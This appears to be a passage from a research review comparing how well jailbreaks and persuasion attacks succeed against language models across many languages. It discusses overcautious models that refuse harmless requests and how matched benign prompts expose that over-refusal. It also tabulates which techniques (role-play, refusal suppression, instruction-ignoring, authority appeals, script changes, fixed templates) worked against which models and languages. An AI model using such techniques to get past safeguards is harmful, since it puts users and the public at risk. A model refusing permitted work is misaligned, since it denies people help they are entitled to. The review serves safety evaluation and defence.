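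Differences between models can't fully explain this, because some models appear in both of the larger studies. Lee and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3's risk score was 28 points lower in Korean, but in Choi and colleagues' study, Korean attacks succeeded against it 99.1% of the time. The most likely reason is that Lee and colleagues converted attacks refined in English into Korean, whereas Choi and colleagues had their automated attacker search for attacks that worked in Korean. Mistral's lower score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker who works in Korean from the start.

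The studies also use different kinds of local content. Lee and colleagues replaced American names with Korean ones and kept the intent the same. KSAFE-MM contains new requests about sensitive subjects in Korean history and society, some of which have no American equivalent. A model might treat a Korean agency much like an American one and still fail to recognize why a claim about a Korean historical event is harmful. KSAFE-MM also uses images, which give harmful content another way past a safeguard, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of culture either.

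The subject matter also differs. Lee and colleagues tested national security and public safety, where developers have strong reasons to train models carefully, while CAGE covers broader categories of harm. CAGE also scores each answer as a success or a failure, while Lee and colleagues weight the details by severity. But the language effect persisted when Lee and colleagues rescored their answers with a yes/no rule, so scoring alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

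The Korean figures in *How I Aligned Your Model* support this account, because they come from plain requests to open models. The table's English and translated columns use all the templates, while the localised column uses only those that could take a Korean name.

| Model | English | Translated into Korean | Localised for Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-32B | 0.2% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 16.0% | 5.1% |
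| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 17.3% | 17.0% |
| Llama-70B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-31B | 6.0% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Four of these five models were less safe in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues found the same for the open models when they removed the attack methods. The lower localised rates also agree with the context effect they found, but this agreement is less meaningful because the templates were not matched.

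But translated attacks sometimes succeed more often than the English originals. The same study also includes prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix, in which nearly every original request already uses some attack method. These prompts succeeded more often in Korean translation than in English against Olmo (12.5% versus 4.1%), Gemma and both Apertus models in the table, and slightly less often only against Llama. The attacks in Lee and colleagues' study may have weakened more when translated because people had refined them heavily against particular models in English.

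Each result is therefore useful for a different threat. Lee and colleagues' risk scores better indicate what happens when someone in Korea translates a polished English jailbreak. The rates from Choi and colleagues are more relevant to an attacker who develops jailbreaks in Korean, though they can't separate the effect of the language from that of the local content.

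## Whether a low rate means refusal, incomprehension or a scoring error

Suppose the library's chatbot is scored as naming the murderer in response to 5 of 100 questions in Korean. It may have refused the other 95. It may have failed to understand most of them and produced nonsense. Or it may have named the murderer 20 times, and the judge missed 15 of those answers. The attack success rate is 5% in all three cases, but the low rate reflects safe behavior only in the first. In the second, an update that improved the chatbot's Korean could make it reveal far more endings. In the third, the chatbot already names the murderer four times as often as the score shows.

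### Answers that are neither help nor refusal

To separate refusal from incomprehension, Choi and colleagues had their judge model sort failed attacks into refusals, where the tested model recognises the harmful intent, and non-engagement, where its answer is irrelevant or incoherent. The rates of attack success, refusal and non-engagement therefore add up to 100%.

The ten widely used models almost always engaged. The researchers also tested 27 local models, each built for a particular country's language, and many of these often failed to engage. Across the 27, attack success and non-engagement had a correlation of −0.81, so the models that looked safest tended to give the most irrelevant or incoherent answers.

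The table shows the seven local models with attack success rates below 35%. The last column, calculated from the other columns, is the share of harmful answers among those that engaged with the request.

| Model | Attack success | Refusal | Non-engagement | Harmful when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 62.9% | 22% |
| Kumru-2B (Turkey) | 17.6% | 37.7% | 44.7% | 32% |
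| Teuken-7B (Germany) | 17.6% | 28.0% | 54.4% | 39% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 3.1% | 72.7% | 89% |
| SOLAR-100B (Korea) | 32.0% | 34.9% | 33.1% | 48% |
| Iberian-7B (Spain) | 32.9% | 40.0% | 27.1% | 45% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 63.7% | 1.6% | 35% |

Param2 refused only 3.1% of the attacks, and nearly nine in ten of its engaged answers were harmful. Its attack success rate was still lower than Sarvam-105B's, so an Indian company comparing only those rates would pick Param2. The last column is an imperfect correction, because the requests a weak model engages with may be unusually easy or hard to refuse.

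Part of the correlation arises because the three shares add up to 100%, so a model with more non-engagement has less room for attack success. If every model refused exactly 20% of attacks, the other two shares would always add up to 80% and their correlation would be −1. If every possible split were equally likely, any two shares would have a correlation of −0.5. The results for individual models are therefore better evidence than the correlation.

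Incomprehension is the obvious explanation for the low rates of CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B. Both models are very small. On Global-MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing would give 25%, CroissantLLM scored 21.6% in French and Kumru scored 23.1% in Turkish. Trendyol-8B, another Turkish model, scored 69.1% and engaged with almost every attack, and 96.9% of the attacks on it succeeded. A Turkish company that replaced Kumru with Trendyol would therefore get a much more capable but far more dangerous model.

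Incomprehension doesn't explain every case. SOLAR scored 82.0% on the knowledge test in Korean, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%, but failed to engage with a third of the attacks. One possible reason is that the judge rates an answer's relevance by whether it addresses the malicious intent. If a model takes a disguised attack at face value and answers harmlessly, the judge may count the answer as irrelevant.

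CroissantLLM's 8.0% is also uncertain. Choi and colleagues excluded 100 of its 450 answers, mostly because the prompts were too long for the model, so the figure represents 28 harmful answers out of 350. If all 100 excluded answers had been harmful, the rate would be 28%. Counting every exclusion as harmful barely changes the correlation for the 27 models, which becomes −0.79.

### Comprehension in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

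People who speak the language can judge directly whether a model understood a prompt. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* translated 400 English prompts about harms relevant to Nigeria, more than half of them new, into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers then scored about 120 answers per model in each language for harm and comprehension. The table gives the English and Yoruba results for four of the six models.

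| Model | Language | Refused | Attack success | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | English | 5% | 60% | 68% |
| | Yoruba | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |

Aya 101, trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, gave harmful answers much less often in Yoruba than in English. It refused none of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 28% of them. If all its harmful answers came from prompts it understood, it gave harmful answers to about nine in ten of those prompts in each language.

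Qwen's 1% is even more misleading. In Nigerian Pidgin, where Qwen understood 87% of the prompts, its attack success rate was 28%, twice its English rate. Gemini's low rate in Yoruba is more reassuring, because the model understood nearly all the prompts and refused more than half. GPT-4o Mini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba, and its attack success rate more than doubled.

The comprehension scores also imply that GPT-4o Mini understands Yoruba better than English, which is unlikely. Its refusal and comprehension rates in English add up to 97%, so the annotators may have scored many of its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done this consistently, since they scored Gemini as understanding 98% of the English prompts while refusing 69%.

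Poor comprehension can also raise a rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so some of its harmful answers were to prompts it hadn't understood. It sometimes repeated a prompt word for word, and annotators may have counted a repeated ethnic insult as harmful content.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

When a model does engage, a high attack success rate in another language can still have several causes. The model may be weak in that language, the language may make refusal harder for every model, or one prompt may have changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to tell a student's ability apart from the difficulty of the questions. Their formula for the probability that a model answers a prompt safely is

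P(safe) = σ( *a* × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The first bracket describes the model and the second the difficulty of the prompt:

- θ is the model's general safety.
- δ is how much safer the model is in this language than in English (negative if it is less safe).
- β is how hard the prompt is to refuse in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
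- *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose the library's chatbot has a general safety of 2 and gets a question of difficulty 0, with *a* = 1. In English, it answers safely with probability σ(2), or 88%, so it reveals the ending 12% of the time. The table shows what could happen in Swahili if the chatbot is slightly weaker there (δ = −0.3) and the language makes questions slightly harder to refuse (γ = 0.2).

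| Question | Calculation | Ending revealed |
|---|---|---|
| In English | σ(2 − 0) = 88% safe | 12% |
| In Swahili, ordinary question (τ = 0) | σ(1.7 − 0.2) = 82% safe | 18% |
| In Swahili, unusual question (τ = 1.5) | σ(1.7 − 1.7) = 50% safe | 50% |

The 50% alone doesn't show which term is responsible. The statistical model separates the terms by comparing results across many chatbots and questions. If one chatbot does worse on every Swahili question, the model attributes the difference to δ. If all the chatbots do worse on every Swahili question, it attributes the difference to γ. If all of them do worse on one question, and only in Swahili, it attributes the difference to τ.

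Separating a language's general difficulty (γ) from the difficulty of individual prompts in that language (τ) requires some prompts that are about equally hard in every language once γ is taken into account. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 that seemed to meet this condition and held their τ close to zero. In simulations with realistic gaps, 27% of their method's choices were wrong when half the prompts had a gap. When those gaps were all in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. The split between γ and τ is therefore uncertain.

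With that caveat, Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%) had the largest shares of prompts that had become harder for models to refuse, beyond the general effect of the language. The share in the other seven languages was between 17% and 27%. Given the same prompt ten times, models also gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages, so a test that sends each prompt once is less reliable in those languages.

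### Models that are less safe in English

Of Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations, 22 had their highest attack success rate in English, higher even than in low-resource languages. With ten languages tested, we would expect about six such configurations if language made no difference. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's average rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

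Incomprehension, which the Yoruba results suggest as an explanation, does not fully account for Grok's lower attack success rate in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find answers that showed incomprehension. It flagged 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages, with the highest share, 4%, in Javanese. Removing these answers, along with requests that the service had blocked, raised the Javanese attack success rate to 16.1%, still 6 points below the English one.

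The check rules out nonsense like that produced by Aya 101 in Yoruba, but not refusals of half-understood prompts, because its instructions counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding. When the researchers read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that did worst in English, they found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. Those refusals could reflect better recognition of harm or more caution towards anything in Bengali.

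On XSafety, another test set, the number of configurations that did worst in English was again 22 of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones. English is not always the safest language, though which models do worst in it depends partly on the test.

### Bad translations and foreign concepts

A high τ shows that a prompt became harder to refuse in another language, but not why. Bad translation is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.10 between τ and automatic measures of translation quality, so translation quality measured this way accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali had an even weaker correlation with τ.

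The native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. The average τ was much higher for the poor translations (0.58) than for the good ones (0.13), but because poor translations were rare, they may explain little of the overall result.

The prompts with the most extreme gaps included six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. For example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car in Bengali, and a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it in Chinese.

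Answers to the Bengali car question were scored as unsafe 57% of the time, although the translation had lost most of the question's harmful meaning. Mistranslation can therefore raise an attack success rate as well as lower it. The scoring scale may partly explain the high rate, since it has grades for refusals and for harmful help but none for a helpful answer to a harmless question.

Some prompts became harder to refuse despite excellent translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these outliers and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI. Five of the 12 had also changed in character, for example by sounding less threatening or less specific.

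Zhang and colleagues call such mismatches a plausible contributing factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The speakers examined only outliers, and ordinary, well-translated prompts might contain just as many mismatches, since the originals were written in English and often refer to American life.

### How often judges agree with people

All of these rates depend on the judge. Researchers usually use Cohen's kappa to compare a judge model's verdicts with people's. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

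Choi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with native speakers on 700 answers from seven countries, and the two agreed on 82.9%. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so kappa is (82.9 − 50)/(100 − 50), or about 0.66. The check didn't cover France or Turkey, the home countries of CroissantLLM and Kumru. The annotators marked answers only as safe or unsafe, so their labels can't be used to test how well the judge distinguishes refusals from non-engagement.

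Zhang and colleagues, who also used GPT-5.2 as the judge, report kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 between its scores and those of two of the paper's authors on 300 answers. Native speakers covered Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the other foreign languages were checked through Google Translate. In Swahili or Javanese, the check can therefore miss anything that the translation lost. The 30 answers per language are also too few to show whether the judge is better in some languages than in others. In Chinese, kappa was 0.56 with one evaluator and 0.90 with the other.

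A larger comparison of three judge models, on 9,450 answers, does show a difference between languages. The judges disagreed about whether an answer was safe 7.3% of the time in Italian, 9.5% in English and 16.0% in Javanese. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge also raised GPT-4o-mini's measured rate of harmful answers from 6.6% to 9.7%.

To see how much such errors matter, Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which they randomly flipped the judge's labels, at rates based on how often those labels differed from people's. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the correlation between attack success and non-engagement was never weaker than −0.766.

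The simulations are reassuring about random errors, which tend to affect all models alike, but as the researchers acknowledge, they can't rule out systematic ones. If a judge misses more harmful answers in Korean than in English, models will look safer in Korean than they are, no matter how many prompts the tester sends.

Some evidence suggests that judge models share errors. On a subset of the answers, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 had a kappa of 0.84 with each other but only 0.59 and 0.69 with the human annotators. Although the annotators may have made some of the mistakes, since each country had only one, agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

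### Local content that judges and filters miss

If judges share errors, those errors are likely to appear on harms that depend on local knowledge. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safety classifiers, which are models that screen prompts and answers for harm, in seven Southeast Asian languages. Each item also has an English version, so researchers can separate the effect of language from that of content.

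The classifiers were modestly worse at recognising harmful prompts in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, scoring 5 to 6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. Local names caused little trouble when a prompt was clearly safe or clearly harmful. The classifiers had more difficulty with prompts that asked for content about things people in a country are not supposed to do, scoring about 36 points lower than on general prompts in both English and the regional languages.

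That figure probably overstates the effect of local content. The score depends on precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful), which falls when harmful prompts are rarer. About 58% of the general prompts were harmful, compared with 22% of those about local taboos. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones in both sets would have a precision of 85% on the general prompts and 53% on the local ones, despite being equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

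The comparison for answers, where the drop was 21 points, is fairer because the share counted as harmful was similar in the two sets (42% and about 38%). But annotators had labelled about 85% of the local answers counted as harmful "sensitive", a category for cases that might upset some people or on which the annotators couldn't agree. The drop therefore reflects ambiguity as well as missing knowledge.

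Tasawong and colleagues also told three models to consider the country's norms. With this instruction, Gemma-SEA-LION, which was trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, scored 7.3 points higher on prompts in the regional languages, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o scored slightly lower. Telling a model to consider culture seems to help only if the model already has the relevant knowledge.

In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of cultural knowledge more directly. They wrote 10,709 scene descriptions for image generators that look ordinary in most places but are offensive in one region, and native speakers confirmed that each was harmful there. A judge model then scored the harm from 0 to 10, once with no cultural information and once acting as an expert on the region, with background on its history and society.

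The average score was 6.92 without the cultural information and 7.74 with it. On 2,648 control prompts, whose harm anyone could recognise, the two versions differed by only 0.02, so the expert role didn't simply make the judge harsher. When the researchers gave the East Asia expert background on Europe instead, its average score for East Asian scenes fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45 it gave with no background.

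The gap of 0.82 points is moderate. It may be too small, because the instructions told every version of the judge which type of harm to look for. It may also be too large, because some of the difference came from general severity. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the gap was 0.58 on the East Asian scenes and 0.25 on the controls. The experts were simulated, and all the prompts were in English.

A more basic problem is that the controls were harmful too. Jang and colleagues had no harmless scenes with the same local symbols, so they can't tell how much of the higher score comes from recognising the offence and how much from suspicion of anything distinctive to the region.

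### Why harmful prompts need harmless partners

The same problem affects attack success rates. The table shows three invented versions of the library's chatbot. Each gets 100 Korean questions about who the murderer is and 100 harmless ones about the same novels, such as when each was published.

| Chatbot | Questions | Answered | Refused | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Harmful | 5 | 90 | 5 |
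| | Harmless | 92 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | Harmful | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| | Harmless | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| R | Harmful | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| | Harmless | 12 | 3 | 85 |

P, Q and R all have an attack success rate of 5%. Measuring non-engagement separates R from the other two, but the tester has to ask the harmless questions to separate P from Q. P can distinguish a request for a spoiler from a request for a publication date, while Q refuses most questions about novels.

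The harmless questions have to match the harmful ones closely. English questions wouldn't show whether Q is overcautious in Korean, and Korean questions about opening hours wouldn't show whether it avoids the subject of novels. If the attack uses the proofreader's story, some harmless questions should use it too, because the chatbot may refuse anyone who claims to be a proofreader. Matched Bengali questions could help show whether Grok's lower rate in Bengali comes from recognising harm or from general caution.

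For one part of Tasawong and colleagues' test, native speakers wrote a safe prompt and a harmful prompt on the same local subject, such as a festival or a public figure. A classifier that flagged every mention of the subject would catch the harmful prompt but also wrongly flag the safe one.

Without such pairs, harmless requests can go unnoticed among the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, and it rated 45 of them (14%) as harmless or open to a harmless reading. A model is scored as safe for refusing one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

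## Whether the same attack methods work best in every language

In studies that compare attack methods across languages, the weakest methods mostly stay weak, but which method works best can change with the language, more so for some models than others.

### The same attacks in English and Spanish

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that accept images as well as text. Experienced red-teamers wrote 363 harmful scenarios in US English, each with a text-only version and one with an image. Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations. Nine American raters scored the English answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and nine Mexican raters scored the Spanish ones. Any score above 1 counted as a successful attack.

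The overall attack success rate was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish, but the models did not all move in the same direction.

| Model | US English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

Pixtral was the easiest model to attack in English, but Qwen was the easiest in Spanish. Adjusting every model's English rate by the same amount would not have predicted this change.

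Ford and colleagues also report that verbal techniques were less effective in Spanish, while attacks using openly harmful images were more effective. The next table shows each verbal technique's odds of success (successes divided by failures) relative to those of attacks that add noise or distractions. If noise attacks succeeded 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), an entry of 3.2 would mean a success rate of 44%.

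| Technique | US English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Response priming | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Strategic framing | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Refusal suppression | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise or distractions | 1 | 1 |
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The attack methods rank in almost the same order in English and Spanish. Only noise and refusal suppression swap places, and the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. A team that chose role-play because it worked best in English would also have chosen well for Spanish, though it would have gained less there.

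These figures directly show only that the other techniques became less successful relative to noise. Because the overall success rate fell and noise accounts for just 33 of the 363 scenarios, the other techniques as a group must also have become less successful in absolute terms.

The claim about images is weaker. In English, the odds of success for openly harmful images were 1.4 times those for attacks that place the harmful text inside a picture. In Spanish, they were 2.2 times as high. But the success rate for all prompts with images fell from 26.7% in English to 22.6% in Spanish, so the rate for openly harmful images may just have fallen less than the rate for the others. The statistical model also appears to include the text-only versions of the same scenarios, grouped by the type of image used in the versions with images. If so, some of the increase in relative odds may come from what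 those scenarios ask for and not from the images.

### What the raters could explain

The language and the raters changed together, so the raters could account for some of these differences. Leniency that applied equally to every model would not reverse the ranking. If the Mexican raters passed a quarter of the answers that American raters would have called harmful, whichever model wrote them, Pixtral's rate would fall from 50.5% to 38%, still well above Qwen's, which would fall from 31.2% to 23%. Lenient raters also couldn't raise Qwen's rate.

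However, raters can be lenient about mildly harmful answers in particular. Suppose half of Pixtral's harmful answers were only mildly harmful, while nearly all of Qwen's were serious. Raters who ignored mild harm would cut Pixtral's rate to about 25% and leave Qwen's near 31%, reversing the ranking even if both models behaved identically in the two languages. This could affect the study's results because an answer needed a harm score of only 2 to count as a success. Qwen's higher rate in Spanish is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Ford and colleagues' interval for the difference between Qwen's harm scores in the two languages included zero.

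The panels might also have disagreed about particular subjects, as raters from different countries did about memes. Raters within each panel agreed with each other at similar rates (70.7% for the Americans and 73.7% for the Mexicans), so each panel was consistent, but the two could still have applied different standards.

### Persuasion in four Indian languages

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) focused on persuasion. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions from ten categories in six persuasive styles each, then used Google Translate to translate the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi.

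Across the four languages, persuasive framing raised the attack success rate by an average of 31.6 percentage points for Gemma3-4B and 39.1 points for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 11.0 points because plain questions already worked so often, succeeding more than 60% of the time in Marathi and Punjabi, compared with 27% in English. A small gain from persuasion can therefore indicate weak refusals.

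The gains from persuasion also depended on the type of harm. For Gemma and Qwen, they often exceeded 60 points on illegal activity, malware and physical harm. On hate speech and fraud in Punjabi, persuasion barely helped attacks on Gemma or even made them less successful.

The table shows average success rates for five models, including Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI. An anchoring prompt opens with a neutral statement that influences how the model reads the request, a priming prompt leads up to the request gradually, and a confirmation bias prompt asks the model to agree with something the user already believes.

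| Style | English | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the purpose | 73.8% | 76.7% | 66.2% | 68.4% | 59.2% |
| Logical appeal | 70.7% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| Anchoring | 66.5% | 73.4% | 65.7% | 66.5% | 60.4% |
| Priming | 64.6% | 70.4% | 66.1% | 66.4% | 56.1% |
| Appeal to authority | 64.6% | 76.1% | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| Confirmation bias | 57.2% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

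Confirmation bias is the weakest style in every language. Appeals to authority rank fifth in English but first in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and second in Hindi. Authority may carry more weight in Indian languages, but these rankings alone don't establish that.

But almost all of this difference comes from Sarvam-M. Appeals to authority worked on it 33% of the time in English and 75% to 83% of the time in the Indian languages. Without Sarvam-M, the English average for authority would be about 72%, within a percentage point of the averages for misrepresentation, logical appeal and priming. Sarvam-M's English figures also include a rate of 97.6%, which is impossible as a simple share of the 30 questions in each category, so Mondal and colleagues must have calculated these figures differently from the Indian-language ones.

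Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, were not generally most vulnerable to the authority style either. On questions about physical harm, misrepresentation was the most successful style against each of them in three of the four Indian languages.

The language of the answer mattered as well. When Mondal and colleagues gave one model, apparently Gemma3-4B, Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, telling it to reply in English raised the attack success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. The increase was 20 points for appeals to authority but only about 3 for logical appeals and confirmation bias, which dropped from third place to joint last. These rankings are rough because each style had 30 prompts, but they suggest the order can change even when the persuasive text stays the same.

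### Two attack methods in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports the clearest reversals. It compares two published attack methods on six models in ten languages. One method rewrites a request in formal logic, and the other puts it inside a fixed template that its creators had optimised against GPT-4o. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of 200 HarmBench requests that drew unsafe answers.

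| Model | Attack method | English | Spanish | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| | Logic | 61.0% | 44.0% | 61.5% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| | Template | 15.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 6.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| | Logic | 6.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| | Template | 0.0% | 14.5% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% |
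| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 13.5% | 4.0% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| | Logic | 66.5% | 57.0% | 56.5% | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| | Template | 47.5% | 23.5% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 87.5% |

Against GPT-4o, the logic method worked better than the template in nine of the ten languages, and the template worked better in Bengali. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the logic method worked better in English, Spanish and German, and the template worked better in the other seven. Both patterns appeared again on AdvBench, so they are unlikely to be chance. Against the three smaller models, the template worked better in every language on HarmBench.

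Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example of what an English test can miss. The template failed in all 200 English attempts but succeeded 45% of the time in Chinese, so a tester who tried it only in English might have dropped it.

A defence can also make attacks less successful in one language and more successful in another. Atil and colleagues tested a prompt that encourages a model to check the safety of its own answers. On GPT-4o, it cut the template's success by at least 89% in nine languages and by 70% in Bengali. On Llama-3.1-70B, it lowered the template's success rate in Chinese from 77% to about 46% but raised it in English from 47.5% to about 84%. A developer testing Llama only in English would have rejected a defence that worked fairly well in Chinese.

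Filters that look for familiar attacks may carry over better to other languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prompt with a fixed collection of English prompts. On test sets made up mostly of stock jailbreak templates, it caught 78% to 92% of attacks across languages while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless prompts. It was unreliable on more varied or reworded requests.

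### Changes to the language itself

Ifebi and colleagues ran their language-based attacks on three small open models, using 385 harmful AdvBench prompts. The attacks included plain translation, mixing languages, changing the script, and what they call translationese, which they produced by translating a prompt back and forth.

Changing the script was the most successful method in several languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 99% of the time in Korean and Hindi and 97% in Chinese, but 0% in French. Mixing languages had moderate to high success rates in languages of every resource level. Plain translation did better than mixing against Llama in Yoruba (100% versus 82%) and Zulu (97% versus 85%), so the Llama results don't support Ifebi and colleagues' claim that mixing works best in the lowest-resource languages.

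The script results need particular caution. Like Ivanova's study, this one counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even an irrelevant one. Some of the 0% compliance rates are also hard to believe. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should change very little. Yet Qwen2.5-7B complied with 90% of the translated Gaelic prompts and none of the converted ones. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely than a special property of Gaelic.

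In the translationese results, translating Korean prompts into another language and back raised the attack success rate against Aya-Expanse-8B from 14% to 51%, and doing the same to Hindi prompts raised the rate against Llama from 15% to 48%. If wording alone can shift a rate by more than 30 points within one language, translation quality could easily change which attack method succeeds most often in any study that relies on machine translation.

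*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison with a test set called CompositeHarm. Half of its 280 prompts are structured attacks, which use devices such as role-play and obfuscation, and the other half are contextual harms, which describe realistic situations without them. Averaged over three open models, the attack success rate was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and 21% to 22% in Kannada and Gujarati.

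Shukla and colleagues report that translation raised success rates more for structured attacks than for contextual harms, but they don't publish separate rates. They also say the contextual prompts contributed little to the results and mostly drew irrelevant or invented answers. If the contextual half contributed nothing, success on the structured half would have risen from about 9% in English to 44% in Gujarati. Translation may have helped the contextual prompts less simply because they rarely worked in any language. These prompts come from a test set for models that also process images, which might explain why they worked poorly as text prompts.

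### Three explanations

One explanation for these differences is that developers tailor safety training to English rhetoric. A model might learn to recognise a manipulative English prompt but not its Turkish equivalent. If so, attacks that fail in English should succeed in other languages. Claude Sonnet 4's results with the template fit this explanation well.

Verbal attacks did worse in Spanish than in English. This may be because the attacks fit English, the language red-teamers wrote them in. Ford and colleagues argue instead that training on English feedback makes models sensitive to English rhetorical patterns. That seems less likely, because a model that could recognise manipulation only in English should be easier to manipulate in Spanish. Lee and colleagues' Korean test also suggests that the attacks fit English, because the open models' apparent advantage in Korean disappeared once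 the requests had no attack method attached.

Another explanation is that models are less capable in some languages. An attack that asks a model to interpret formal logic or write a detailed answer works only if the model can do so. In Telugu, the logic method succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B only 27% of the time, compared with 66.5% in English, even though plain requests succeeded much more often in Telugu than in English. The Punjabi experiment also supports this, since the persuasive text stayed the same and only the language of the answer changed.

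Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, found a similar effect with an attack that disguises a request as a data-labelling task. Two Gemini models were given the task in English and told to answer in English, Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The attack succeeded less often than in English in 11 of 12 comparisons. Against one model, its success rate on financial crime fell from 100% when the model was told to answer in English to 33% when it was told to answer in Arabic. Weaker writing in Arabic can't explain that whole drop, because the model often ignored the instruction and replied in English. The study is small, with 30 prompts per condition.

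The template worked on Claude in Chinese but never in English. Ability does not explain the difference, since Claude presumably handles English at least as well. Ifebi and colleagues' measurements inside their three models also suggest that comprehension is only part of the problem. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's activations, even when the model often failed to refuse, so the activations apparently encoded the harm. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers, so poor comprehension is a more plausible cause there.

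The remaining possibility is that persuasion works differently on people in different cultures, and that models learn those differences from human writing. None of these studies measured how persuasive the prompts were to people. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), simulated donors were more receptive in Japanese than in English, but the donors were language models, so the difference could come from the simulation. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most effective of 11 strategies varied with the model and the subject even within one language. If a different method works best in Hindi, that alone is therefore not evidence that Hindi speakers are persuaded differently. Talokar and colleagues also found that language had little effect on attacks against agents.

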